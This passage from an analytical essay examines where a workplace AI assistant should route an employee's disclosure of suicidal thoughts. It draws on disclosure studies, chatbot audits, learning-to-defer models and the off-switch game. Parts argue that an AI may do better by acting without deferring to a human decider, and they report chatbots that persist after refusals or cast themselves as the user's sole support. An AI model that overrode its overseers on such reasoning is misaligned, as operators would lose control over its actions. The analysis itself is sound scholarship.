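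But many of the 26 said they had answered truthfully, because they had no suicidal thoughts at that moment. Ten had been drinking when they attempted suicide, and several described attempts they had not planned. People can't disclose thoughts they haven't had yet, whoever the recipient is. An assistant that is available at midnight may therefore receive disclosures that a doctor's questionnaire at ten in the morning misses.

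### Soldiers with and without their names

Soldiers who answer questions about their health are in a position close to Dana's because their employer collects the answers. US soldiers leaving a war zone must fill in a health form under their own names, and the answers go into their medical records. In 2008, Christopher Warner, an army doctor, and colleagues invited 2,500 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq to also answer mental health questions anonymously, and 1,712 did. *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, gives the results, which Warner published in 2011.

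In a similar study in early 2009, a British team handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately to 611 UK personnel in Iraq (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012, *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*). One version asked for a name, service number and address, and the other did not.

| | With name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| **US soldiers** | | |
| Depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% |
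| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Worry about conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| **UK personnel** | | |
| Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% (difference could be chance) |
| Agreed "I would be seen as weak" | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Agreed "It would affect my career" | 41.1% | 41.8% |

If the American volunteers were typical of their brigade, about three quarters of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts did not report them on the form that carried their names. They may not have been typical, since soldiers with something to report may have been more willing to volunteer. The two American forms also differed in more than the name, because the named form went to the army and many soldiers believed that a bad result would delay their journey home.

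In the British survey, the two groups differed almost only in whether the form had the person's name on it. The researchers promised everyone that no commander would see individual answers and that they would refer nobody for care. Under those conditions, the gap for common mental disorders was small enough to be due to chance, which fits the idea that much of the American gap came from where the form went. The gap for PTSD remained, though it is based on only 20 people. Shame could explain it, since people with their names on the form were also less willing to admit that they feared looking weak. Distrust of the researchers' promise could also explain it, since about a quarter of each group thought that a visit to a mental health service would not stay confidential.

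Office workers can resign, and they don't have to answer questions about suicide before they can go home. The size of the American gap is therefore a poor guide to how many employees would hide their distress from a workplace assistant, though the gap suggests that some probably would.

### What a promise of confidentiality changes

Neither military survey varied the recipient at random. Ford and colleagues came closer in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). They randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear a recorded appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

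Hearing a promise of confidentiality raised the share of pupils willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%. Of the pupils who heard a promise with exceptions, 62% said they would return to that doctor, compared with 72% of those who heard an unconditional promise.

Because assignment was random, the doctor's words are by far the most likely cause of the differences. But the pupils were reporting on an anonymous form what they would do with an imaginary doctor. Even after a promise of confidentiality, more than half would still have kept sensitive matters to themselves, so worry about confidentiality was only one of the obstacles.

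An honest doctor can't promise complete confidentiality, because doctors have to report some dangers. A workplace assistant can promise even less if the employer can read its conversations. Any promise that matched the doctor's would be false, and an employee who believed it would disclose more to the employer she was trying to avoid.

Who runs a service also affects whether people trust it. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed 1,295 high school students and found that 68% had concerns about the privacy of a school health centre. A quarter would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. A school health centre resembles an EAP in that people may want to keep a problem from the institution that provides the service. Clinicians often leave confidentiality unclear. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, cites research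 in which most adolescents had never discussed it with their mental health provider.

### When an answer triggers a phone call

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, used a procedure much like an AI hand-off. They followed people who had recently thought about killing themselves and had them answer questions on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If someone rated their active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours to assess the danger.

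Participants therefore had a reason to answer 2. Of the 81 who remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, 59% had hidden or understated them at least once, and 32% had done so repeatedly. Among those who had considered hiding or understating their thoughts, the most common reason was not wanting the call. About half of this group feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation.

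The researchers had tried to prevent this by explaining that survey answers alone would never bring emergency services to the door, and that they would delete the person's location after each call. None of the 78 assessments they completed during the study led to the police or a hospital. Many people were evidently still afraid despite being given accurate information.

Employed participants were somewhat more likely than others to hide their suicidal thoughts. Knorr and Ammerman suggest that these participants may not have wanted a private conversation at work. Of the 43 participants who said what would make them comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts, 23 wanted the team to drop certain safety procedures or make them optional, but three said it helped to know someone would check on them.

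All participants faced the same rule, so the study doesn't show how many would have understated their thoughts if no call had followed. The caller was a trained stranger with no stake in their jobs. If a call from someone like that deters some people from disclosing their thoughts, a call from HR would probably deter more.

That last step is a guess. No published study appears to have compared what employees disclose to a workplace AI when they are told it will alert different recipients. An experiment could randomly assign staff to see a notice naming a crisis line, an EAP or HR, but explicit disclosures are rare. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, 0.15% of users a week, a company with 10,000 active users would see about 15 people disclose each week, or five for each notice. Researchers would also have to accept the risk that someone in the HR group might stay silent and die. Asking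 staff what they would tell the assistant in a hypothetical situation would be safer, but it would measure only intentions.

Deterrence also depends on who people believe will see their disclosures, which may differ from who actually sees them. If an employer sent every disclosure to HR without telling employees, very few might be deterred at first, because they wouldn't know. More would stop disclosing once an employee discovered how HR had found out and told her colleagues.

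### Why people tell a chatbot instead

Among the 202 participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% had turned to AI partly to avoid burdening or worrying someone, 53% feared judgment or misunderstanding, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared going into hospital because nobody else could watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

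Only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason, while 49% gave a reason to do with other people, such as being a burden. The fear of being a burden also depends on the recipient. For example, a daughter who doesn't want to frighten her mother may have no such worry about a paid counsellor. Isolation doesn't fully explain why people didn't disclose, since only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

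Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. For about 40%, the crisis began with a distressing event involving another person, such as a death, an affair or a family fight. One participant could turn only to the boyfriend who was causing the problem. Dana has a similar difficulty, because the people officially there to support her are employed by the same company as the manager she is complaining about.

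### What people want after they disclose

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to go through with it. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

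To compare groups, the researchers turned each person's ranking of the six responses into a score. Three responses offered resources or a hand-off, and three kept the conversation going. The score is the average rank of the conversational responses minus the average rank of the resource and hand-off responses. It ranges from +3 (5 − 2), for someone who put all three resource and hand-off responses at the top, to −3, for someone who put them all at the bottom.

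| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

On average, the people at highest risk had almost no preference between the two kinds of response, so the falling scores do not mean that they rejected help from humans. The average could also be near zero because some of them strongly wanted a human and others strongly did not.

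A more basic limitation of the ranking for Dana is that it did not specify who the human would be. Someone who ranked the option last may have imagined a police officer, while someone who ranked it first may have imagined a patient counsellor. The two groups might have agreed much more if the researchers had named the recipient. Participants did care about privacy, rating openness about the limits of privacy second in importance among seven chatbot qualities, after honesty about uncertainty and limitations and well above emotional warmth.

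### Whether people follow the suggestion

A user who approves of a referral may never act on it. In the same survey, 89.1% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them thought it should, but those suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person. They were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions to contact a professional were.

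The researchers expressed these links as odds ratios, where 1 means no association. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio was 2.00 for friends, family and peers. If 20% of people would otherwise contact someone they trust, the odds are 1 to 4, and doubled odds of 1 to 2 correspond to 33%. The ratio for professionals was 1.09, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 1.86, which is consistent with either a useful effect or a harmful one.

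It would be a mistake to conclude that chatbots should stop mentioning professionals. Participants answered one survey about the previous 12 months, from memory, and several things besides the chatbot's advice could produce these numbers:

- Someone with close friends is likely to mention them, which prompts the chatbot to suggest them, and she might have called them anyway.
- Someone who did call a friend may remember the suggestion better than someone who ignored it.
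- Chatbots suggest professionals to nearly everyone, which leaves few people to compare with.
- Many participants were already in therapy, which predicted contact with a professional better than anything else did.

A trial that randomly varied whom the chatbot suggested could settle the question. Until then, the result is a good reason to test suggesting friends and family. It also fits the most common worry in the survey. A person who believes she is a burden may need encouragement to call her sister more than she needs a hotline number she already knows.

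After talking to a chatbot, 20% of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues sought professional care, 18% talked to a peer such as a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. One person calmed down enough to phone a therapist in the morning. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. But only four of the 53 participants described active suicidal thoughts, so most were not the people suicide lines are mainly meant for. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity, and four in five participants were satisfied with the chatbot, so people with worse experiences may be missing from the sample.

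A person may take back a disclosure when a human follows up. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than a day later. Some may have felt better by then. If an HR officer calls Dana in the morning to ask whether she meant what she wrote, she could easily say she had been tired, and the officer could close the matter in good faith.

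### After the user says no

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked users and mental health professionals about chatbots that decline to discuss something and refer the user elsewhere. They surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 of them. Users objected to particular recipients. One avoided the 988 lifeline because a call might bring the police and because the line had once checked her location. Another felt infantilised when, during a chat about alcohol and ageing, a chatbot told them to see a doctor.

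The audit by Nepal and colleagues showed that chatbots almost never ask about such objections, so they seldom learn of them. How long a chatbot keeps recommending outside help after a user refuses it depends heavily on the model. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94, out of a possible ten. In all five model lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

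A chatbot could stop referring the user and still address the danger. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked once the user had changed the subject, although it nearly always went back to recommending help. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A lonely user might find that comforting but also take it as a reason not to call anyone.

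The chatbots persisted only slightly longer when the danger was greater. They kept making the referral through about 1.3 more refusals from a user who intended to act than from one who passively wished to be dead. Severity made a bigger difference after a change of subject, when the odds that a chatbot would return to the referral were about ten times as high for the user who intended to act.

The audit used scripted users, so it can't show whether persistence gets real people to help or drives them away. The researchers also tested the models without operator instructions. If Dana's employer had instructed its assistant to recommend HR, a persistent model might recommend it ten times in a row. Dana may be refusing HR rather than all help, and the assistant could find out by asking her why.

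### Are preferences a poor guide in a crisis?

A suicidal person may be badly placed to judge what would help. Crises often pass, but during one people may be unable to imagine that anything could improve. Nepal and colleagues point to help negation, a pattern in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. On this view, high-risk participants' weaker interest in hand-offs is part of the problem, and a system that respects it may let them die. Suicidal people may also be wrong to believe that they are a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, though the experiments did not involve suicidal crises.

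People's later accounts give this argument some support. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice had been right. He also lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, about 68% of participants said the phone assessments had reduced their suicidal thinking at least a little.

The daily surveys were less encouraging. When someone's suicidal thoughts were worse than usual, their next score on a scale from 4 to 20 was 0.27 points lower after a call than without one. Participants who had been in an average or good mood reported less positive feeling after a call than they otherwise would have. The benefit might have faded before the next survey, or people might have remembered the calls as more helpful than they were.

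High-risk participants may also be cautious for better reasons than help negation. Twenty-one people in the Varadarajan survey had stayed in a psychiatric hospital within the past year, and they knew what a hand-off can lead to. We can't tell from the survey whether participants' caution came from distorted judgment or from experience.

Even if people in crisis misjudge what would help them, their preferences still predict what they will do. The assistant can override Dana's wishes tonight only because she has already written the message. A clinician told Tang and colleagues that when she has to escalate a suicide risk, clients often feel she has broken their trust and decide to tell her nothing more. The clinician can hope to repair the relationship in later sessions, but an assistant that alerts someone may never get that chance. Dana's colleagues may also learn from her case to keep quiet.

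How much of this loss an operator can prevent depends partly on whether the fear is accurate. Some therapy clients expect to be hospitalized if they admit to mild thoughts, and a clinician can correct that belief, though many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants hid their thoughts despite a careful explanation. An employee's fear of HR is harder to correct because the hiring experiments suggest that it is partly justified, and a clearer notice might only confirm it. To remove the fear, the employer would have to send disclosures to someone else.

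## When deferring to a human makes a distressed person safer

An AI system defers when it leaves a decision about a user to a person instead of making the decision itself. The usual argument for deferring when someone is in distress goes like this:

1. The AI may misjudge what the distressed person needs.
2. A human can judge it better.
3. The human will use that judgment for the distressed person's good.
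4. So the person is safer if the AI defers.

The conclusion depends most on the third premise, which is easy to leave unstated if one pictures a crisis counsellor, for whom it is usually true. Good judgment makes a recipient with bad aims more dangerous. Suppose Dana's manager reads her message and works out exactly how ill she is. He can use this to help her, but if he wants her gone, he can use it to dismiss her when she is least able to fight back.

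### Who judges better

AI systems make mistakes with distressed users. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited did make a referral, perhaps because the simulated users stated their suicidal thoughts plainly. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a study in which models answered questions about suicide appropriately when the risk was very low or very high, but departed from expert judgment when it was in between. Dana's risk falls in that middle range, because Dana has suicidal thoughts but has mentioned no plan.

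Humans make mistakes too, and some models already judge replies to suicidal people better than many humans do. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a test in which three models from 2024 rated possible replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of trained mental health professionals usually are. ChatGPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. The test is weak evidence about who would help Dana better, because current models are far more capable in general and rating replies is easier than helping someone through a bad night.

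Clinicians are poor at predicting suicide. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, describe a meta-analysis of patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. Clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high risk did not harm themselves. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a study of how well clinicians could rank patients by suicide risk. Given one patient who later died by suicide and one who didn't, they would have ranked the first as higher risk about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

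AI doesn't solve this, because suicide is even rarer than the suicidal crises that chatbot companies try to detect. Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation that if everyone in the United States took a 99% accurate test, only 1.3% of the people it flagged would die by suicide.

A human's advantage therefore lies mainly in being able to act, rather than in forecasting. A person can sit with Dana, take away her tablets, prescribe treatment or change her shifts, and an assistant can't. The second premise is much more plausible if it means that humans can do more. But someone who can do more to help Dana can often use that ability to harm her, so the case for deferring still depends on what the human wants.

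### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have a precise theory of when a program should hand a decision to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) called this problem "learning to defer". The program receives a case, such as a photograph of a mole, and either gives an answer or passes the case to a human.

Earlier methods gave the program a fixed penalty for every case it passed to a human, so it passed on the cases where its confidence was lowest. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the human's expected error on that particular case. In their example, a program often misses melanomas without pigment, so the older method would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor misses them even more often, the program should answer despite its low confidence. The two methods agree only when the human does equally well on every case.

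Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, defined a system's total loss as the program's loss on the cases it answers plus the expert's loss on the cases it defers. If loss comes only from wrong answers, it is lowest when the program defers whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. For example, a program that is 70% sure of its best answer should defer to an expert who gets 80% of such cases right.

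Suppose the assistant judges the seriousness of Dana's condition correctly 70% of the time, and an experienced HR officer does so 80% of the time. The rule would send her case to HR. An officer who judges her condition correctly might arrange sick leave, or might warn the company's lawyers that she could sue. Both count as successes under the rule, because it measures only whether the officer's judgment was correct.

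Researchers have modelled many kinds of flawed expert. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were strongly biased against one group or inconsistent from case to case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) allows for experts who get tired or whose biases change over time, and its program tracks the expert's recent performance. These flaws all lead to wrong answers, whereas an HR officer with a conflict of interest can get the answer right and still use it against the employee.

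Mozannar and Sontag allow any penalty for deferral, so a designer could include the harm that a recipient such as this officer does to the user. To estimate that harm, the designer would need records of what HR officers did after reading messages like Dana's and what happened to the employees. No one appears to have published such records.

These models also assume that the same cases arrive whoever the expert is. That makes sense for photographs of moles, which look the same whoever examines them. But Dana can decide not to write her message if she knows HR will read it.

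### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to the question of aims by asking when an AI system has reason to let a human stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or forbid it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

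If the human is rational, waiting for them to decide is never worse than the robot's other options. It is better whenever the action could, by the robot's estimate, either help or harm, because the human will allow a helpful action and stop a harmful one.

A small example shows how much this depends on who decides. Suppose the assistant could ask for Dana to be moved to another team. Moving is worth +4 to her if the new team is friendly and −2 if it would isolate her, and staying is worth 0. The assistant thinks the new team is equally likely to be friendly or isolating, while Dana knows the team and can tell which is true.

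| Who decides on the move | Calculation | Value to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, without asking anyone | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) | 1 |
| Dana | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 | 2 |
| Someone who approves half of all moves for reasons unrelated to her good | ½ × 1 | 0.5 |
| Someone who approves only if the move would harm her | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) | −1 |

Asking Dana doubles the value of the move, because she turns it down when it would hurt her. Asking a department head who approves transfers based on the budget halves the move's value, even if the department head bears her no ill will. If the decision goes to a manager who wants her to resign, the manager approves only a move to the isolating team, which leaves her worse off than if nobody had proposed a move.

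Most recipients fall between these extremes. Let *q* be the chance that the recipient makes the choice that is better for Dana. The value of deferring is then 3*q* − 1, which is more than the assistant's 1 only if *q* is above two thirds. A well-meaning recipient can fall short of that because they know too little, and a knowledgeable one because they have other aims. Training helps the first kind of recipient but could make the second worse.

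More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, waiting can be its best choice only if, on average, the human becomes more likely to approve an action as it becomes more beneficial. This condition applies however uncertain the robot is. Even an assistant that knows almost nothing about Dana's situation therefore has no good reason to defer to someone who tends to reject actions more often the more beneficial they are.

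In the original game, the person with the switch is also the person whose interests the robot is trying to serve. This is also true when an assistant asks Dana what she wants, but not when it notifies HR. The game therefore gives a strong reason for an assistant to let Dana decide, and a much weaker reason to let other people decide about her.

Dana may not be a perfect judge either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to let a toddler switch off a self-driving car on the way to preschool. Despair could also make Dana turn down a move that would help her, although someone in a suicidal crisis is not a toddler. If she chose correctly 80% of the time, deferring to her would still be worth 1.4. At 60% it would be worth 0.8, and the assistant would do slightly better by acting without asking. Deferring to a doctor who chose correctly for her 90% of the time would be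 worth 1.7. The arithmetic leaves out respect for her wishes, which is a separate reason to ask her.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a version of the game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Even if the human is perfectly rational, the AI may do better by acting without waiting for the human's decision. An HR officer who has read one late-night message likewise knows very little about Dana's life.

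### How much misalignment a recipient can have

People often rely on someone whose interests differ from theirs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. Their paper is about when humans should delegate to AI, but the reasoning also applies to deferring to a human. They weigh how accurate the other party's beliefs are, how closely its values match one's own, and its reach, or what it can do.

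Handing every decision to an HR officer requires near-perfect alignment. Roughly, Dana would have to agree with the officer's ranking of the options in every decision that might come up, if she knew what the officer believed and wanted. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. An officer who cares mostly about the company may still be the right person to approve a shorter working day, because only HR can do it and the company loses little by agreeing. An instruction to send all "wellbeing issues" to HR is closer to handing over every decision, since nobody knows in advance what those issues will be.

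Who receives the message can also change which decisions come up. Once HR has it, someone may ask whether to send Dana for a medical examination or tell the company's lawyers, questions a crisis counsellor would not face.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that lets either a human or an AI choose a project. The best project is worth *B* to the organisation, but the human prefers another, which is worth only *αB* to it. The "congruence parameter" *α* measures how well the human's interests align with the organisation's, and equals 1 if the human's choice is as good for the organisation as the best project. The AI finds the best project with probability *E*. If *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should always have the final decision, however much effort the human makes, because even a human who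 knows everything about the projects will choose the one worth *αB*.

Suppose Dana takes the organisation's place, and the option that suits HR gives her 40% of the benefit of the best option. An assistant that finds the best option half the time would then serve her better than the HR officer, however diligent the officer was. But this comparison overrates the assistant, because Athey and colleagues assume that an AI which finds the best project will choose it, whereas Dana's employer wrote her assistant's instructions. If those instructions also put the company first, she would do better with somebody outside the company than with the assistant or the officer.

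### The safety value of a hand-off

None of these models counts people who stay silent. The safety value of a hand-off is the expected good it does for users minus the expected harm, including what it costs to lose disclosures. A simple formula for each person in distress is

*V* = *d*(*hB* − *cH*)

where

- *d* is the chance that the person discloses her distress, given who she thinks will receive it
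- *h* is the chance that someone who discloses gets effective help, and *B* is how much good that help does
- *c* is the chance that the hand-off harms someone who discloses, and *H* is how much harm it does.

A person who says nothing counts as zero. This means only that the hand-off has done nothing for her, and she may be in great danger.

The table applies the formula to 100 people in distress, with *B* = 10 and *H* = 6. All the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the actual values. Their order roughly follows the evidence on who people confide in and what can happen afterwards.

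| Policy | *d* | *h* | *c* | Value per person who discloses | Value per 100 people in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify HR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Refer to an external EAP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 148 |
| Signpost a crisis line | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 83 |
| No hand-off | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 14 |

For HR, 20 of the 100 people disclose. On average, each gains 0.3 × 10 = 3 and loses 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, for a net gain of 1.2 each, or 24 in total.

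HR does almost as much good as the crisis line for each person who discloses, but only about 30% as much for the whole group. The difference comes almost entirely from the people who said nothing. An employer that reviewed only the cases HR had handled would miss this loss and might conclude that its policy worked about as well as a crisis line.

The crisis line scores lower than the EAP because few of the people who see the number get effective help. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line. The crisis line would match the EAP if its *h* rose from 15% to about 26%. HR would have to give effective help to 92% of the people who disclosed to match the EAP.

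#### When HR is worse than nothing

Notifying HR does less good as harm becomes more likely. Once *c* is above about 0.38, it does less good than no hand-off. Above 0.5, the average person who discloses is worse off for it. At a *c* of 0.3, notifying HR is only slightly better than no hand-off, so a modest error in the invented numbers could reverse that ranking.

An employer could raise disclosure by not telling staff that HR reads their messages. If people then disclosed as freely as they would with no hand-off, *d* would rise to 0.7 and HR's value to 84, about the same as the crisis line's. Once people found out, the value would return to 24, and employees might start to doubt other services too. If 30 people disclosed to the EAP instead of 40, it would lose 37 points, more than the HR policy was worth. If HR did more harm than good, secrecy would expose more people to that harm.

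#### Who stays silent

The formula assumes that people who stay silent would have benefited as much as those who disclose, which is probably wrong. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people at higher risk showed a weaker preference for resources and hand-offs, so a hand-off policy may silence the people who most need help.

Suppose help is worth 30 to each of 20 people at high risk and 5 to each of the other 80, which keeps the average at 10. If the 20 people who disclose to HR all come from the lower-risk group, each gains 1.5 on average but loses 1.8. The total value for all 100 people falls from 24 to −6, although the number of disclosures hasn't changed.

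#### If the AI itself helps

The invented numbers may underrate the conversation with the AI. In the same survey, 107 people said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important to them, and 61% of them said AI often helped them do so. They had all chosen to use AI for support, so they probably find it more helpful than other people would. Participants who had recently been suicidal reported more AI behaviour that could facilitate harm.

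If the conversation effectively helped another 15% of those who disclosed under each policy, the value of handing off to HR would rise to 54, no hand-off to 119, the crisis line to 173 and the EAP to 208. The policies under which more people disclose would gain more. As AI gets better at supporting distressed people, a policy that frightens them away from it therefore loses more help.

### Objections to the formula

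#### Imminent death matters more than anything else

A damaged career can recover, so it seems wrong to weigh it against a death. If help prevents a death, *B* should be very large. With *B* at 1,000 and everything else unchanged, notifying HR is worth about 6,000, compared with about 3,500 for no hand-off. The EAP and the crisis line are still better than HR, because people have to disclose their distress before anyone can help them.

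The objection is strongest when the person has already told the assistant what is wrong and is in immediate danger. If Dana writes that she has swallowed her tablets, the assistant no longer has to wonder whether she will disclose it. She needs someone who can reach her in time, which means an ambulance. Sophie Rottenberg's death, which NPR reported, shows that leaving everything to the chatbot can also be dangerous.

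But few cases are so clear, and an operator that treated every worrying message as an emergency would nearly always be wrong. Teismann and colleagues estimated that, among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, there would be about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide over a year. Over a single day there would be about 4,600, because so few patients die by suicide on any given day.

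The ordinary benefits and harms apply to the other 4,600 people. If help is worth 1,000 to the one person who would have died and 10 to everyone else, the average *B* is only about 10.2. If saving a life is worth 10,000 times the ordinary benefit, the average is about 32, so the result depends on how one values a life. These patients had also not necessarily said anything alarming, and someone who says she intends to die tonight is in far more danger than someone with a worrying score.

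Teismann and colleagues describe an approach that avoids prediction by assessing how severe a person's state already is, including whether she intends to act, has a plan and has begun to carry it out. If the threat is serious and plausible, the clinician acts without estimating the odds, much as doctors do with chest pain. An assistant following this approach would respond urgently to the tablets and more gently to Dana's original message.

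An intervention can be unsafe even when the stakes are high. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of forced treatment in Allegheny County, found that the risk of death rose after involuntary hospitalisation for patients whose cases were borderline. These patients made up about 40% of the people hospitalised involuntarily in the county, according to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025). *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* reports that hospitalisation also made them more likely to face criminal charges. In such cases, the decision has to account for the risk of death from intervening as well as from not intervening.

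#### Other people may be harmed

The formula includes only harm and benefit to the distressed user, so it is incomplete when that user threatens to kill a colleague. The harm a warning might prevent could easily outweigh any harm it does to the user.

Even then, a warning can prevent harm only if the person reveals the threat. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compares homicide rates across US states that adopted laws based on *Tarasoff* at different times. Homicides rose by about 5% after states required therapists to warn potential victims. Edwards suggests that patients may have avoided treatment that would have kept them from becoming violent.

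That is a large effect for a law about therapists, since many people who kill have never seen one. Other changes in the same states might explain part of it, although Edwards ran several checks. The study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives overall, but a therapist who knows that a patient is about to shoot someone should still warn the victim.

Dana hasn't threatened anyone, but her message affects other people. Her colleagues may be suffering under the same manager, and the accusation might be unfair to him. HR can look into both possibilities if she makes a complaint, which doesn't need to mention suicide.

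#### Someone should be accountable

Unlike an AI system, a human who mishandles a crisis can lose a licence or a job, or be made to explain the decision in court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a similar point about using AI to settle disputes. It argues that a judge's legitimacy rests on a system of accountability, and that it is unclear how to build one for independent AI agents. On this view, a human should decide what happens to Dana even if an AI would decide slightly better.

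This is a good argument for making a human answerable for the decision, but HR officers answer mainly to the employer. An officer who protected the company at Dana's expense might well have done what the job required. A clinician answers to a professional body that can discipline her for neglecting a patient, which is closer to the accountability Dana needs. The people who choose the assistant's default recipient can also be held responsible for that choice, even if they never read the messages.

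Making a human accountable does little good if they merely approve what the software suggests. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that a person overseeing an AI needs enough time, information and incentive to challenge it. Athey and colleagues show why that person might not make the effort. In their model, people do less to find out the facts when the AI has the final decision, which the researchers compare to falling asleep at the wheel. An HR officer who receives forty automatic alerts before lunch may not think carefully about any of them, despite being formally responsible for them all.

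#### Recipients can be combined

An assistant doesn't have to choose between a counsellor who can talk to Dana tonight and an employer who can move her to another team next week. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) describes an extension of learning to defer in which a program can answer a case itself or send it to one of several experts, each of whom can have a different cost. The program chooses only one expert per case, but one disclosure may need several recipients.

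Combining recipients works well if people trust all of them. Suppose an assistant offers both the EAP and the crisis line, only 40% of people disclose, and the two services never help or harm the same person. Then *h* is 0.55 and *c* is 0.07, and the combination is worth 203, more than either service alone. Disclosure might be higher than 40%, since someone who distrusts the EAP can call the crisis line.

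Adding an automatic alert to HR has the opposite effect. People who fear HR will stay silent however many good services are on the list, so disclosure would probably fall to 20%, the rate for HR alone. A second recipient adds help only for people who still disclose, so even if HR and the crisis line never helped the same person, the combination would be worth only about 52, compared with 83 for the crisis line alone.

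HR does less damage if Dana can decide later whether to contact it, because she can then talk to the assistant without HR finding out. This works only if her employer can't read the conversation, or can at least be trusted not to.

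## Rules for choosing the recipient

Dana's employer chooses where its assistant sends her. But the developer of the underlying model restricts what the employer can tell the assistant to do, and some US states have laws on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users.

### What developers let an employer decide

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by priority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system rules, instructions from the business that built the application, and then the user's instructions. If Dana's employer built its assistant on an OpenAI model, the employer's instructions override hers when the two conflict.

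Under one root rule, the model must not encourage self-harm, must tell a user at risk that people and resources can help, and must advise her to get help immediately if she is in imminent danger. The rule also applies when a user only hints at self-harm. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and OpenAI wants the model to respond to the danger instead of naming a shop.

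A separate, more detailed passage on mental health tells the model to gently encourage people to seek more support, to offer crisis resources where appropriate, and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. But this passage has only user-level authority, so an employer can explicitly override it.

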